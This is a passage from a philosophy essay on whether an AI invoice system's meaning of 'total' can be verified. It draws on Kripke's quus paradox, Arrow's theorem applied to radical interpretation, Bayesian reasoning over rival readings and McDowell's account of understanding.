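"Fish and whales" ranks first on charity because it makes everything Karl says true. "All water animals" comes second because it makes him wrong only about lobsters, which he rarely mentions, and "fish only" comes last because it makes him wrong about whales, which he mentions all the time. "All water animals" ranks first on compositionality because it makes jellyfish, starfish and shellfish all kinds of fish. "Fish only" comes second because it makes sense of "fishbone" but not of those three words, and "fish and whales" comes last because it makes sense of none of the four. On naturalness, "fish only" ranks first, "fish and whales" second,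 and "all water animals" last, because it lumps whales together with worms and corals.

Suppose Mary goes by the majority. "Fish only" beats "fish and whales" by two constraints to one, and "fish and whales" beats "all water animals" by two to one. But "all water animals" beats "fish only", also by two to one. Whichever she picks, another interpretation does better on two of the three constraints. Giving points for each place doesn't help, because each interpretation comes first, second and third once, so all three tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) credits the Marquis de Condorcet with discovering this paradox of voting, which he published in 1785.

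Arrow showed that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Applied to interpretations, his conditions on an acceptable procedure are these:

- It works whatever rankings the constraints produce.
- It always gives an overall ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every constraint ranks one interpretation above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No constraint is a "dictator", whose strict preferences always prevail.
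- How two interpretations compare overall depends only on how the constraints rank those two.

With more than two alternatives, no procedure meets all five conditions. In a 2020 paper, Hattiangadi argues that either Arrow's theorem or a variant of it applies to the radical interpreter, according to the abstract on her Stockholm University research page. She concludes that radical interpretation is impossible and that Lewis's argument for supervenience, which depends on it, fails.

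A separate argument reaches a similar conclusion without any voting. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson ask whether an interpreter could work out the beliefs and desires of a woman called Karla from her choices. Her choices reveal only the combined effect of how likely she thinks something is and how much she wants it. For example, a 60 per cent chance of something she values at 10 and a 40 per cent chance of something she values at 15 both come to 6. Some versions of decision theory separate the two, but they either require more consistency than any real person has or use information that the interpreter could not get. One version relies on whether Karla would rather learn that if there is chicken for dinner there will be white wine, or that if there is beef there will be beer. She can choose between the two meals, but no choice she could make would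 reveal which of these conditional statements she prefers.

### Replies to the voting argument

Arrow's requirement that a procedure work for any rankings makes sense for elections, because voters can change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Susan Hurley's observation that a moral criterion's rankings cannot change in this way, and the same seems true of Mary's constraints. Given all the facts about Karl, charity ranks the interpretations of him in only one way. Hattiangadi could answer that Mary's method should work for anyone, and that charity will rank the readings of "fish" differently for a speaker with different beliefs. Morreau, writing about how scientists choose between theories, proved a version of Arrow's theorem that suits this answer, because it needs a rich variety of rankings but not every possible one. To use it, Hattiangadi would have to show that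 the rankings vary enough across possible speakers.

Mary might also escape the theorem if the constraints provided more than a ranking. Suppose each interpretation gets a grade of excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible on each of the three constraints, and Mary chooses the interpretation with the highest median grade. "Fish only" gets poor for charity, good for compositionality and excellent for naturalness, so its median is good. On the same constraints, "fish and whales" gets excellent, poor and poor, for a median of poor, and "all water animals" gets acceptable, excellent and terrible, for a median of acceptable. Mary therefore chooses "fish only", which is the right interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades.

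But the result depends on how strict the grading is for each constraint. If the grades for compositionality change from excellent, good and poor to acceptable, poor and terrible, their order stays the same, but "all water animals" now wins. Mary therefore needs to know that a "good" for compositionality counts as much as a "good" for naturalness. Hattiangadi tentatively suggests that no such common measure exists, and that charity and naturalness cannot be traded off because they are incomparable.

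If that made a best overall choice impossible, scientists would face the same problem. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, lists the criteria that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought scientists use to choose theories: accuracy, simplicity, consistency, scope and fruitfulness. These can conflict just as Mary's constraints do. Okasha (2011), in *Theory choice and social choice*, argued that Arrow's theorem threatens such choices, but that scientists can escape it by using richer information than rankings. He later defended the comparison between theory choice and social choice in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*. It would be odd if scientists could balance their criteria sensibly and Mary could not. One relevant difference is that scientists can learn from experience which ways of balancing simplicity against accuracy tend to produce successful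 predictions, whereas Mary has to deduce what Karl means from the non-semantic facts and reflection alone.

In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) objects that the voting model gets Lewis's theory wrong. In the version he criticises, one voter, Ms Charity, judges how well an interpretation fits the evidence Karl has had, and another, Ms Rationalisation, judges how well it makes sense of what he does. Neither considers what Karl would have done if his evidence had been different. But suppose Karl is afraid of clowns. Part of that fear is a disposition to run away at the sight of red noses and silly shoes, which he has even if he never meets a clown. A compromise between two voters who both ignore the disposition must ignore it too. In Lewis's theory, evidence and behaviour are parts of a single causal role, and nobody can judge them separately.

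Elliott would accept a voting model with different voters. "Fit" would measure how well an interpretation matches the causal roles of Karl's states, and "humanity" would mainly break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. In Arrow's terms, this makes fit a dictator, or very nearly one, which avoids the theorem. A dictator is a serious fault in an election but harmless when the voters are criteria. The proposal does less well with quus-like readings. They fit the causal roles of Jones's states as well as addition does, so the choice depends on humanity. If humanity is judged by naturalness, Boghossian's doubt about natural functions returns.

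A primitivist will reject Lewis's theory anyway, because it defines beliefs and desires by their causal roles. Someone who already accepts that meaning is unanalysable does not need the voting argument to conclude that Mary will fail. For other people, the failure of each method of deduction is a fairly good reason to think she will fail but, given the replies, not a proof.

### What the evidence is compatible with

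Even if Mary cannot work out what Karl means, the facts about him may still settle it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that talk of what an interpreter could know is only a vivid way of asking which facts determine which others. So to apply Mary's case to the invoice system, we have to ask in what sense the evidence is compatible with rival meanings.

Evidence is logically compatible with a rival if reasoning alone cannot rule out that both are true. It is metaphysically compatible if both are true in some possible world, and compatible under the laws of nature if both are true in some possible world that has our laws. For example, reasoning alone does not rule out H2O without water, but no possible world contains it. A dropped stone hangs in the air in some possible worlds, but none of them has our laws.

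The three senses of "primitive" give different results. The table assumes that someone has complete non-semantic evidence about the system and its surroundings.

| Sense of "primitive" | Logically compatible with rivals? | Metaphysically compatible? | Compatible under the laws of nature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanalysability | Yes | The claim does not say | The claim does not say |
| Supervening primitivism | Yes | No | No |
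| Independent primitivism | Yes | Yes | Only if no law of nature connects meaning with the non-semantic facts |

Real evidence is never complete. For example, sixty batches without a credit note are compatible with reading B, whether or not primitivism is true. Further tests can deal with that kind of gap, but the argument is supposed to show that something would remain unverified after all possible tests.

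Premises 1 and 2 guarantee only logical compatibility. Reaching metaphysical compatibility requires a further principle, such as that whatever is conceivable is possible. Gasparri grants this principle for the sake of argument but says that this is a large concession, since many philosophers reject it. Even with the principle, some rivals are harder to conceive than they seem. In one of his examples, Rebecca lives in a world that is supposed to match ours except that "red" means blue and "blue" means red. Someone shows her a blue mug and asks her to write down its colour. She writes "red", where our Rebecca writes "blue", so the ink on the page differs and the worlds do not match. To make them match, she would need some further peculiarity, such as a habit of writing the wrong word. Similarly, reading B of the invoice instruction produces the totals that A requires only when combined with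 a systematic mistake, whereas reading C produces them without one.

Supervening primitivism reveals a flaw in the argument as stated. If it is true, complete evidence about the invoice system is metaphysically incompatible with every meaning except the one the system has. Premise 3 is then false, and the evidence meets the condition in premise 4. But the bookkeeper still cannot verify what the system means, because she cannot tell which meaning the evidence is compatible with. A defender of the argument should therefore change premise 4 to require that the verifier be able to recognise that the evidence excludes the other meanings.

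The change helps, but the argument then depends on how people can recognise such things. The chemists who identified water with H2O relied on experiments whose results were logically compatible with other theories.

A similar point applies to independent primitivism. Hattiangadi holds a view of this kind. According to Stockholm University, she argues in the book she is writing that intentionality does not supervene on the non-intentional facts but still depends on them contingently. So there could be laws that, in our world, connect what Karl means with his brain, his behaviour and his surroundings. If there are such laws, a duplicate who means quus is possible in the way a hovering stone is. Someone who knew the laws could work out what Karl means, though nobody could discover the laws by reflection alone.

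### Strong and weak verification

Premise 4 requires strong verification, which rules out every rival hypothesis. Weak verification requires only that the evidence support one hypothesis well enough for people to know it or rely on it.

Mathematics achieves something like strong verification, and so does formal verification, a branch of computer science. A programmer writes a specification in a formal language and proves that a program satisfies it. The specification might be that, for every list of amounts, the output is their sum. The proof covers infinitely many lists, including those too long for any computer to process. It therefore excludes a program that follows reading C, which no amount of testing could do.

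Such a proof would not refute the impossibility argument, because the two have different subjects. The proof takes for granted what the symbols in the specification mean. If the sceptic says that "+" in the specification stands for a quus-like function, he can reinterpret every line of the proof to match. The proof also concerns a program, not the physical machine, whose wires may melt. Most importantly, it does not concern understanding. A program of a few lines can provably add up a column of invoices without meaning anything by "total". To verify that the invoice system carries out the bookkeeper's instruction, someone would first have to translate her English into a formula, and so choose between A and B, and the proof would be equally valid if they chose wrongly.

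No empirical science meets the standard of strong verification. Every emerald examined so far has been green, but this is logically compatible with the hypothesis that emeralds are "grue", that is, green if someone examines them before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The grue hypothesis will eventually be tested, whereas no test will ever separate A from C, but some hypotheses about the past are just as untestable. Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world might have begun five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. No evidence could be incompatible with this, but palaeontologists still know that there were dinosaurs.

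If premise 4 requires only weak verification, the argument fails, because evidence can be compatible with a rival meaning without supporting it equally well. A clear scan is compatible with a tumour too small to see, yet doctors reasonably rely on it. Repairing the argument would require showing that all possible evidence supports the rival meanings equally. Test results do seem to support A and C equally, since both predict exactly the same totals, so any reason to prefer A must come from other evidence or considerations. But a batch with a credit note can help to distinguish A from B.

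### Other people

If the argument succeeds for AI systems, it also succeeds for people. Other people's evidence about the bookkeeper concerns what she says and does, what goes on in her brain, and her history and surroundings. If meaning facts are primitive, this evidence is compatible with rival meanings in the same sense as before. The argument's main support is Mary's failure with Karl, who is an ordinary man. If her failure shows that nobody can verify what the invoice system means, it also shows that nobody can verify what Karl means.

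Someone who believes the argument can accept this and consistently say that no one has ever strongly verified what anybody else meant. But then the conclusion gives the bookkeeper no reason to trust the system less than a human clerk, since she has relied on clerks for years without strong verification of what they meant. The believer could go further and say that there is no knowledge without strong verification. In that case nobody knows what anyone else means, and the believer cannot know whether readers have understood the argument. This position is consistent but uncomfortable for a primitivist, because much of the appeal of primitivism was that it preserved the ordinary belief that Jones means addition, and people ordinarily take themselves to know such things about one another.

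The alternative is to find a difference between people and AI systems. Perhaps Jones knows what she means without inferring it from her behaviour. Other people have brains like hers and learned to count in a similar way, so she can reasonably suppose that they mean addition too. The invoice system is much less like her. Its developers also trained it on text that people wrote, which could explain why it answers like someone who understands, whether or not it does.

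These are good reasons to be more cautious about the system, but the argument still fails. Jones's neighbours are not her perfect duplicates, and on independent primitivism even a perfect duplicate could differ from her in meaning. Her reasoning about them therefore provides only weak verification. Anyone who accepts weak verification for people has given up premise 4 and needs a new reason to think that no evidence could be good enough for a machine.

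Consciousness might provide such a reason. Pautz argues that a person's beliefs cannot change radically while their conscious experiences and their dispositions to act consciously stay the same. In his example, Karl, who is hungry and has no language, is eating ice cream for the first time. For ten seconds, the symbols in his brain that would ordinarily encode "this tastes horribly bitter" replace the usual ones, while his experience and behaviour continue as before. Pautz thinks Karl obviously still believes the ice cream tastes good. If he is right, conscious experience limits what a person can believe, and an AI system without experiences would lack this limit. But people learn about each other's experiences from behaviour and brains, so this evidence is also inconclusive. And if Hattiangadi is right, even an interpreter who knew every truth about experience could not deduce the facts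 about meaning.

Lewis's theory suggests a further difference. As Elliott explains, it identifies Karl's beliefs by the causal roles his inner states typically play in Karl's kind, so an interpreter has to understand human beings in general before she can interpret Karl. It isn't clear what kind the invoice system belongs to. The candidates include copies of the same model, language models in general, and perhaps even the people whose writing it learned from. A state might typically play one role in copies of the model and another in language models generally. A primitivist who rejects Lewis's definition of belief can still take this problem seriously, because anyone who reasons from what is typical has to decide which other systems to compare with this one.

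In one respect, however, the evidence about the system is better than the evidence about a clerk. Its developers can record every activation while it handles a batch, then repeat the batch as often as they like with a single amount changed. They can also alter one part of the network and see whether the total changes. Nobody can test a clerk this way, and a clerk would remember the earlier batches.

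## Inferring a primitive fact from its effects

A fact can lack an explanation and still have effects. Before anyone knew about electrons, experimenters tested an object for electric charge by touching it to an electroscope, whose strips of gold leaf spring apart when charged. If meaning facts are primitive, the bookkeeper might be in a similar position. She cannot deduce what the invoice system means by "total" from its totals and weights, but she might infer it as the best explanation of what she observes.

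One thing can be evidence of another without being its effect. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, although neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure leads to both. So there could be evidence for a primitive meaning fact if it explained what people observe, or if it regularly accompanied something that did.

### What meaning addition explains

If someone asks Jones for 68 + 57, she is disposed to say 125, even if she keeps the answer to herself. Boghossian thinks she has this disposition partly because she means addition by "+". Similarly, she applies "dog" to a beagle and not to a cat or a tree partly because of what she means by the word, and partly because of her eyesight. Boghossian uses this point against dispositional theories of meaning, but a primitivist can also use it to show how there can be evidence of what someone means. If meaning addition explains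 Jones's disposition to answer 125, then the disposition is evidence that she means addition, much as spots are evidence of measles.

Boghossian presents this as an intuition, and someone who doubts that meaning explains anything may not share it. But linguists routinely make inferences of this kind. Some children say "sleeped", which they have probably never heard an adult say, so imitation is a poor explanation. The hypothesis that they are following a rule that adds "-ed" to form the past tense explains the mistake and predicts others like it.

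The linguist Noam Chomsky defended such inferences against Kripke, who had suggested in a footnote that his argument threatens any linguistics that explains what people say by the rules they have grasped. According to McNally and McNally, in *Chomsky and Wittgenstein on Linguistic Competence*, Chomsky thought this the most interesting general criticism of his programme and devoted a chapter of *Knowledge of Language* (1986) to it. He answered that linguists use all the evidence they can find to construct the best theory they can of the state of a speaker's language faculty, and that if this theory includes a rule, they are entitled to say that the speaker follows it. The evidence never proves the theory, but that is also true in physics.

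Stainton (2006), in *Meaning and Reference*, describes the method behind this reply. Researchers posit hidden realities that would explain what they observe, accept evidence from any source and try to connect their theory with the rest of science. Because they don't have to reduce the theory to anything else, a primitivist can adopt the method, but would apply it to a different subject. According to the Chomskian arguments that Stainton sets out, a science of language cannot describe how words relate to things in the world, and "Jones means addition by '+'" seems to describe such a relation.

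McNally and McNally argue that Chomsky's reply fails because it depends on a notion that Wittgenstein discredited. They distinguish psychological from logical compulsion, using the example of someone who has learned to "add 2" and has to write 1002 after 1000. The compulsion is psychological if she is so strongly inclined to write 1002 that no alternative occurs to her, and logical if the rule she grasped settles in advance that only 1002 is correct. A theory about the state of her language faculty could explain the inclination, but it is less clear how it could establish which answer is correct. This is easier for primitivists, who hold that what she means settles which answer is correct and that nothing more basic explains how. They still have a problem with evidence, because the theory that Jones means addition and the theory that she means a quus-like function predict the same answers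 in every accessible case.

### Five hundred batches

The invoice system can illustrate numerically how much this kind of inference can achieve. Suppose that before any testing, the bookkeeper assigns prior probabilities of 0.5 to reading A (the plain sum), 0.4 to B (credit notes left out) and 0.1 to C (the quus-like reading). A clerk then checks 500 random batches and tells her that the system reported the plain sum every time, but doesn't say which batches contained credit notes.

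Bayes's theorem gives the probability she should now assign to each reading:

new probability = (prior × chance of the evidence if the reading is the right one) ÷ (the sum of these products for all the readings)

We assume for now that the system makes no mistakes. If it means A or C, it was certain to report the plain sum 500 times. If it means B, it could do so only if none of the 500 batches contained a credit note. One batch in a hundred contains one, so the chance of this is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.0066. The three products are 0.5 for A, 0.0026 for B and 0.1 for C, which add up to 0.6026.

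| Reading | Prior | Chance of 500 plain sums | After 500 batches | After a test with a credit note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.830 | 0.833 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.0066 | 0.004 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.166 | 0.167 |

For the last column, the bookkeeper designs a batch with invoices for 400 and 250 and a credit note for 50. The system reports 600, which eliminates B after the last several hundred random batches had failed to.

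In practice, systems make mistakes. If a system that means B would include a credit note by accident one time in a hundred, then a report of 600 makes B about a hundred times less probable relative to A, and a few more results like this make B's probability negligible. The only way to defend B is then to suppose that the system makes the same mistake every time, which would need separate justification.

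The tests leave A five times as probable as C, as it was at the start, because each result is equally likely under both readings and so multiplies their probabilities by the same amount. If one person starts out thinking A five times as probable as C and another thinks it a thousand times as probable, no number of batches will bring those ratios closer together, even though accumulating evidence often brings people with different priors into agreement.

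The same is true of a fourth hypothesis, N, on which the system means nothing but behaves exactly as if it meant A. Suppose the bookkeeper gives N a probability of 0.5 and halves the others, to 0.25, 0.2 and 0.05. After the credit note test, A rises to 0.3125, C to 0.0625 and N to 0.625. N is still twice as probable as A, and the bookkeeper is more confident than before that the system means nothing, even though it has passed every test.

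This odd result arises because N includes the claim that the system behaves as A requires, so eliminating B raises the probability of N just as it raises that of A. But a system that means nothing could also behave as B requires. If she divides the 0.5 for meaninglessness among the three patterns of behaviour in the same proportions as the three readings, then eliminating B's pattern leaves the probability that the system means nothing at 0.5.

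Passing a test should raise the bookkeeper's confidence that the system means something only if the system is more likely to pass if it does than if it doesn't. Suppose she rewords the instruction in twenty unfamiliar ways and the system handles all of them. If a system that meant A had a 90 per cent chance of doing this and one that meant nothing had a 30 per cent chance, the result would triple the odds of A over N. But those percentages already assume that meaning affects how a system behaves, or at least goes along with something that does.

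### Simplicity and the priors

The natural reason to give A a higher initial probability than C is that A is simpler, since C needs an extra clause about very long numbers. C is one of infinitely many quus-like readings, which differ in where they depart from A. Nobody can give them all the same probability, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity. So anyone who uses probabilities here has to favour some untestable readings over others, although this alone does not show that A should be the one favoured most.

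Kripke rejected the appeal to simplicity. *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language* (Wright 1984) quotes him as saying that a Martian might find quus simpler than addition. That is harder to dismiss for a machine that learned to calculate very differently from us. But Kripke's main objection is that simplicity can only help to decide between genuine hypotheses, and if there is no fact about whether Jones means plus or quus, there is nothing for the simpler hypothesis to be right about.

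Wright replies that Kripke's objection assumes the sceptic's conclusion, that there is no fact about what Jones means. He also compares the sceptic's reasoning with the puzzle about grue emeralds. If a finite record of past use gave no rational basis for preferring one hypothesis over another, that puzzle would have no solution, and few people would give up induction that easily. Kripke's objection has even less force against a primitivist, who already believes that there is a fact about what Jones means.

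The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related proposal by James Shaw, that we mean addition because it is the most regular and uniform way to continue the applications we clearly get right. Primitivists will not accept this as an account of what meaning consists in. But they could accept that people's meanings tend to be regular, which would make regularity a reason to expect A.

Wright's own objection to simplicity is better. Jones can tell that 125 fits what she means by "+" without reviewing her past answers and working out which hypothesis explains them best. Except in very unusual circumstances, people do not use inference to find out what they mean. Kripke makes a similar point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends it to David Lewis's proposal about natural functions, and adds that what Jones says she means normally has an authority that her opinions about naturalness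 lack.

The objection is much weaker when the meaning is someone else's. A dentist may be right to infer that a patient has toothache, even though the patient does not infer it. Likewise, even if the invoice system somehow knows directly what it means, the bookkeeper has to rely on evidence. The objection is also mainly a problem for theories on which simplicity or naturalness makes it true that Jones means addition, since their defenders have to explain how she knows this without thinking about either. Treating simplicity only as evidence about other speakers avoids this difficulty.

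### How Jones knows what she means

Kripke thought a primitivist could not explain how Jones knows what she means if she does not infer it, but Wright argues that the ordinary idea of an intention provides an explanation. Suppose a landowner intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses. The intention covers endless situations he has never thought about, including trespasses by people he will never meet. Still, he knows what he intends, and it would be odd to ask him how he knows. Jones's state of meaning addition could be an intention of this sort, with a general content that covers every pair of numbers.

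The sceptic will say that any words she uses to state the intention are open to a quus-like reading. Wright replies that she knows what she intends without relying on the words, and this is how she recognises that they state it correctly. He also thinks that the sceptic's demand for some other kind of fact to support this knowledge would undermine much more than meaning. Suppose a man remembers seeing rain yesterday, and a sceptic asks him to prove it without relying on any knowledge of what he has perceived. Damp ground and newspaper reports will not be enough, because they fit other explanations too, so by the sceptic's reasoning nobody would ever know what they had seen.

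Wright admits that the ordinary notion of intention might be incoherent, and claims only that Kripke's sceptic has not shown that it is. This leaves open how a finite mind can have an intention with so much content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright later suggested that a person's best judgement about what she intends helps to determine what she intends. That would explain why what she says about her intentions carries such authority, but it takes judgement as primitive.

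An older version of the idea concerns intentionality in general. Kriegel, in *The Epistemology of Intentionality*, discusses Mark Textor's reading of Franz Brentano, the philosopher who made intentionality central to the study of the mind. On this reading, intentionality is primitive, and people learn what it is only by attending to it in their own minds. Brentano said that explaining thinking to someone who had never noticed himself thinking would be like explaining red to a blind man. Kriegel prefers a reading on which such attention reveals only part of the nature of intentionality, and analysis supplies the rest. On either reading, Jones could know what it is for a thought to be about something without knowing that Jones's own thought is about addition and not a quus-like function. Only something like Wright's account explains how Jones could know that.

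If that account is right, it also gives a better reason than simplicity for favouring A over C. Jones is a finite calculator and knows that she means addition. Other people can say the same about themselves, and apparently nobody has ever discovered that they had meant a quus-like function. These cases would support a low prior for C, provided that what holds for people also holds for machines.

### Whether the weights leave anything to explain

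A critic might accept everything said so far about Jones and still deny that meaning could explain what the invoice system does. Together, the system's weights, its input and the random numbers it uses to pick tokens determine every report. An engineer who has recorded all three can recompute a report token by token without mentioning what the system means. So a primitive state of meaning A seems to have no causal role, and it makes no sense to infer a further cause from events that already have a complete explanation.

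Jaegwon Kim raised the corresponding problem for human minds. If events in Jones's brain are enough to make her say "125", a separate mental cause seems to have nothing left to contribute. Nobody can recompute a person's answers from her neurons, but most scientists assume that the neurons are enough to produce them. If they are, and the critic is right, then what Jones means does not explain her answers either, and Boghossian is wrong about her too. The objection therefore gives no reason to treat machines differently from people unless something besides neurons helps produce people's answers.

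Some primitivists may believe that a primitive state of meaning acts on the brain and changes what the neurons would otherwise have done. If so, the critic's argument does count against machines in particular. An engineer can check each multiplication in the invoice system and find no gap where such a state could intervene, which would be evidence that the system means nothing of its own. But this reasoning requires a gap in the physical explanation of what people do, and nobody has found one.

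A supervening primitivist can reply, more plausibly, that the system's workings and surroundings guarantee both its totals and its meaning, so the meaning does not compete with the workings as a cause. Boghossian notes that supervenience alone does not require explanations that appeal to meaning to be restatable in terms of dispositions. The meaning could therefore explain something that a list of weights and activations does not.

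Stephen Yablo gives the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle being scarlet is enough to make the pigeon peck, but its being red is a better explanation, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson one too. A complete record of the calculation likewise contains far more detail than the report depends on. Suppose the company replaces the system with a model that has none of the same weights, and it also reports 600 for the test batch. The two records might have almost nothing in common, but "It takes credit notes to be part of the total" would explain both reports and predict what each model does when the bookkeeper rewords the instruction.

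This answers the objection about weights, but a similar objection arises at a higher level. "It adds up all the amounts, including the negative ones" is just as general and does not mention meaning. It is also true of a pocket calculator, which nobody credits with understanding. A primitivist can point to behaviour that this description leaves out, such as asking whether a misprinted amount should count. But one can always extend the description, even into a long account of the system's internal states and what they cause, without mentioning meaning. Behaviour and internal structure can show that the system has states that work as a grasp of A would in a person. But explaining the totals does not settle the further question of whether those states come with meaning A.

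On the independent primitivist's view, a duplicate that meant nothing could produce the same totals. If meaning does not act on the system's workings, the totals can only be indirect evidence of it, as a falling barometer is of a coming storm. There would have to be laws under which systems with certain structures also have meaning. The totals would then be evidence of the structure, and the structure would be evidence of the meaning.

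### Calibrating on ourselves

Thermometer makers can mark where the mercury stands in melting ice and in boiling water because they can tell, without consulting the thermometer, that the ice is melting or the water is boiling. Someone who wants to infer meaning from structure likewise needs cases in which both are known. If each person knows directly only what they themselves mean, every known case is human.

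The human cases have a great deal in common. The people in them have living brains, are conscious, and learned to count with their fingers and other people's help. Compare two laws that fit all of them:

- Broad law: anything with a certain functional structure means addition.
- Narrow law: anything with that structure and a living brain means addition.

Every person who means addition supports both laws equally, just as every correct batch supports both A and C. Someone who starts out thinking the laws equally probable will still think so after studying a billion more people. Only a machine whose meaning was already known could provide evidence for one law over the other, but without a law nobody knows what any machine means. A machine's own statement doesn't help, because its training on human writing could explain the statement under either law.

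Differences among people show some of what meaning does not require. Deaf people who think in sign language mean addition, so hearing is unnecessary. A sleeping accountant still means addition by "+", which suggests that no particular experience is needed at the time, though it does not show that a creature with no experiences could mean anything. Reasoning of this kind can remove many conditions from the narrow law, but not the condition of having a living brain, because everyone in the sample has one.

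Boghossian's example of a creature that calculates best in noise and harsh light gives a reason to expect a broader law. If such a creature could mean addition, the law cannot depend on the details of human psychology, and a test that treats human patterns of error as signs of understanding would give the wrong result for it. But the creature is still a living thing, and the example shows only that some structure other than the human one would be enough, without showing which.

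Scientists in other fields extend their measurements well beyond the cases they began with. Astronomers know how hot the Sun's surface is without putting a thermometer there, because they have a theory of how heat affects light and have tested it on hot objects on Earth. With such a theory, they can tell which features of the original cases matter. This is harder for meaning if primitivism is true, because no such explanation connects structure with meaning. Researchers would have to find the laws connecting the two without understanding why those laws hold.

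Someone looking for a law that links physical facts to primitive meaning facts could start from existing work. Many philosophers have tried to reduce meaning to a relation between brain states and the environment. Kriegel suggests that, from Brentano's point of view, the relation they describe is only a correlate of successful mental acts and not the nature of intentionality. The relation would then fail as a definition of meaning, but it would still provide the correlate that such a law needs.

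Some imagined cases fall between people and machines. In an argument about consciousness, David Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. If Jones went through this and still knew directly what she meant by "+", she would be a known case of meaning without a living brain. But she would say she knew even if she didn't, because the chips would produce the same words. The rest of us would have only her testimony, although it would be strange if she lost a lifelong ability to mean things without ever noticing a difference. Even if we believed her, she would show only that a silicon copy of a human brain can mean addition, and language models are not copies of brains.

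According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller now holds that it is a primitive fact that Jones's intention concerns addition and not quaddition. But he also thinks that what she intends depends partly on her being human, because humans respond to training so similarly that it almost always succeeds. If he is right, known cases of human meaning may provide little evidence about a system that responds to a different kind of training.

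The bookkeeper can include her uncertainty about the laws in her calculation. Suppose she thinks the broad and narrow laws are equally probable, and engineers show that the invoice system has the structure both laws mention. Under the narrow law, the system means nothing of its own. Under the broad law, it means A or C, and she thinks A is five times as probable as C. Her confidence that the system means A should then be half of 0.833, or about 0.42. More batches will not raise it, but evidence for the broad law would.

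## Recognising understanding within a shared practice

When the bookkeeper calculates probabilities, she infers a meaning from the invoice system's reports. Some primitivists think meaning is irreducible but not hidden, because people who share a language can usually hear what is meant without inferring it. If a clerk tells her that Tuesday's total was 600, she hears him say that the total was 600, rather than hearing a string of noises and then inferring what he means by them.

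### Understanding without interpretation

The philosopher John McDowell blames Kripke's paradox on the assumption that whatever is in Jones's mind when she understands "+" needs interpreting before it can settle which answers are correct. Since every interpretation can be interpreted in turn, the interpreting never ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDowell thinks we should reject the assumption instead of looking for an interpretation that needs no further interpreting. Someone who understands "add 2" writes 1002 after 1000 without first choosing between readings of the instruction.

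McDowell says something similar about listeners. Child explains that McDowell distinguishes two levels of describing speech. One mentions meaning, as in "She said that the post-box was red", and the other mentions only sounds, as in "She made the sound 'The post-box is red'". McDowell calls the first level "bedrock" because he thinks we cannot sensibly describe language at any deeper level. The sounds still matter, since nobody could be following rules if people's use of them became too disorderly, but a description of the sounds alone doesn't capture what anyone says.

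He also objects to the idea that understanding someone involves predicting the sounds she will make. If it did, whenever a speaker began to use a word strangely, we would have to conclude that we had never understood her. Sometimes that is the right conclusion, but sometimes we did understand her and her use of the word then changed. Child replies that a difference in her earlier dispositions could separate the two cases, so they do not undermine supervenience. But he agrees with McDowell that knowing what someone means does not normally depend on an inference from sounds.

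If McDowell is right, the argument that nobody could verify an AI's understanding has a gap at premise 3, the claim that evidence about behaviour and structure always fits rival meanings. That premise holds only if we describe the behaviour without mentioning meaning. The clerk's making certain sounds is compatible with his having meant almost anything, but his saying that the invoices came to 600 is not. If the bookkeeper can know what he said just by listening, her evidence is not neutral between rival meanings.

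The same reply deals with the quus-like reading C, which no number of batches could make less probable relative to A. When one colleague asks another for the day's total, the second colleague hears a request for a sum. She doesn't need evidence against C, because she never had to choose between readings. But this helps with the invoice system only if a listener can hear a meaning in the system's words, which is what the bookkeeper wanted to find out. The bookkeeper assumes the answer if she describes the system's report as "saying that the total is 600", but if she describes it as printing "600", premise 3 is as plausible as before.

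Some critics think that McDowell's account of understanding is mysterious. *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*, a paper on his reading of Wittgenstein, takes seriously the objection that it reinstates a form of platonism. Platonism here is the view that the structure of reality already guarantees what our words mean, and Wittgenstein is usually thought to have undermined it. If Jones's understanding settles infinitely many answers without any interpretation, it may seem to have the kind of power that platonists believed in. McDowell responds that this seems puzzling only from a confused frame of mind, which philosophy should help us leave. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can still ask what makes standards of correctness possible without expecting a reductive answer.

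### Meaning from the inside

Barry Stroud reached a similar position by thinking about how people use words. One of his main examples is a tiny language Wittgenstein invented, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" or "Pillar!" and an assistant brings the right stone. Ginsborg (2011), in *Inside and Outside Language*, explains that for Stroud the whole use of these words is open to view. The shout is an order only because people have a practice of making and responding to such shouts. A teacher has succeeded once the assistant brings the right stones, and does not also have to connect the words with something in the assistant's mind.

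Stroud thinks that reducing meaning to behaviour is hopeless, even though this account sounds like such a reduction. To say what the builder is doing with the word, one has to say that he is ordering a slab, and ordering already involves meaning. A full record of the sounds and movements would leave out the ordering. Stroud concludes that nobody can explain meaning "from outside", without supposing that anyone means or understands anything. He thinks Kripke's paradox comes from an impossible demand for facts that someone could recognise without having a language and from which they could learn how to use one.

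Ginsborg objects that "from outside" has two senses. An explanation might be meant to teach language to someone who has none, which cannot work by instruction because they would have to understand the instructions. Or it might be meant for people who already speak, and avoid words such as "means" and "orders". "When he hears 'Slab', he brings a slab" is an explanation of the second kind, because it uses the concept of a slab without attributing understanding to anyone. Stroud's point about instruction rules out only the first kind. The objection seems right, so rejecting all reductive theories needs some other support, such as Boghossian's argument from finitude.

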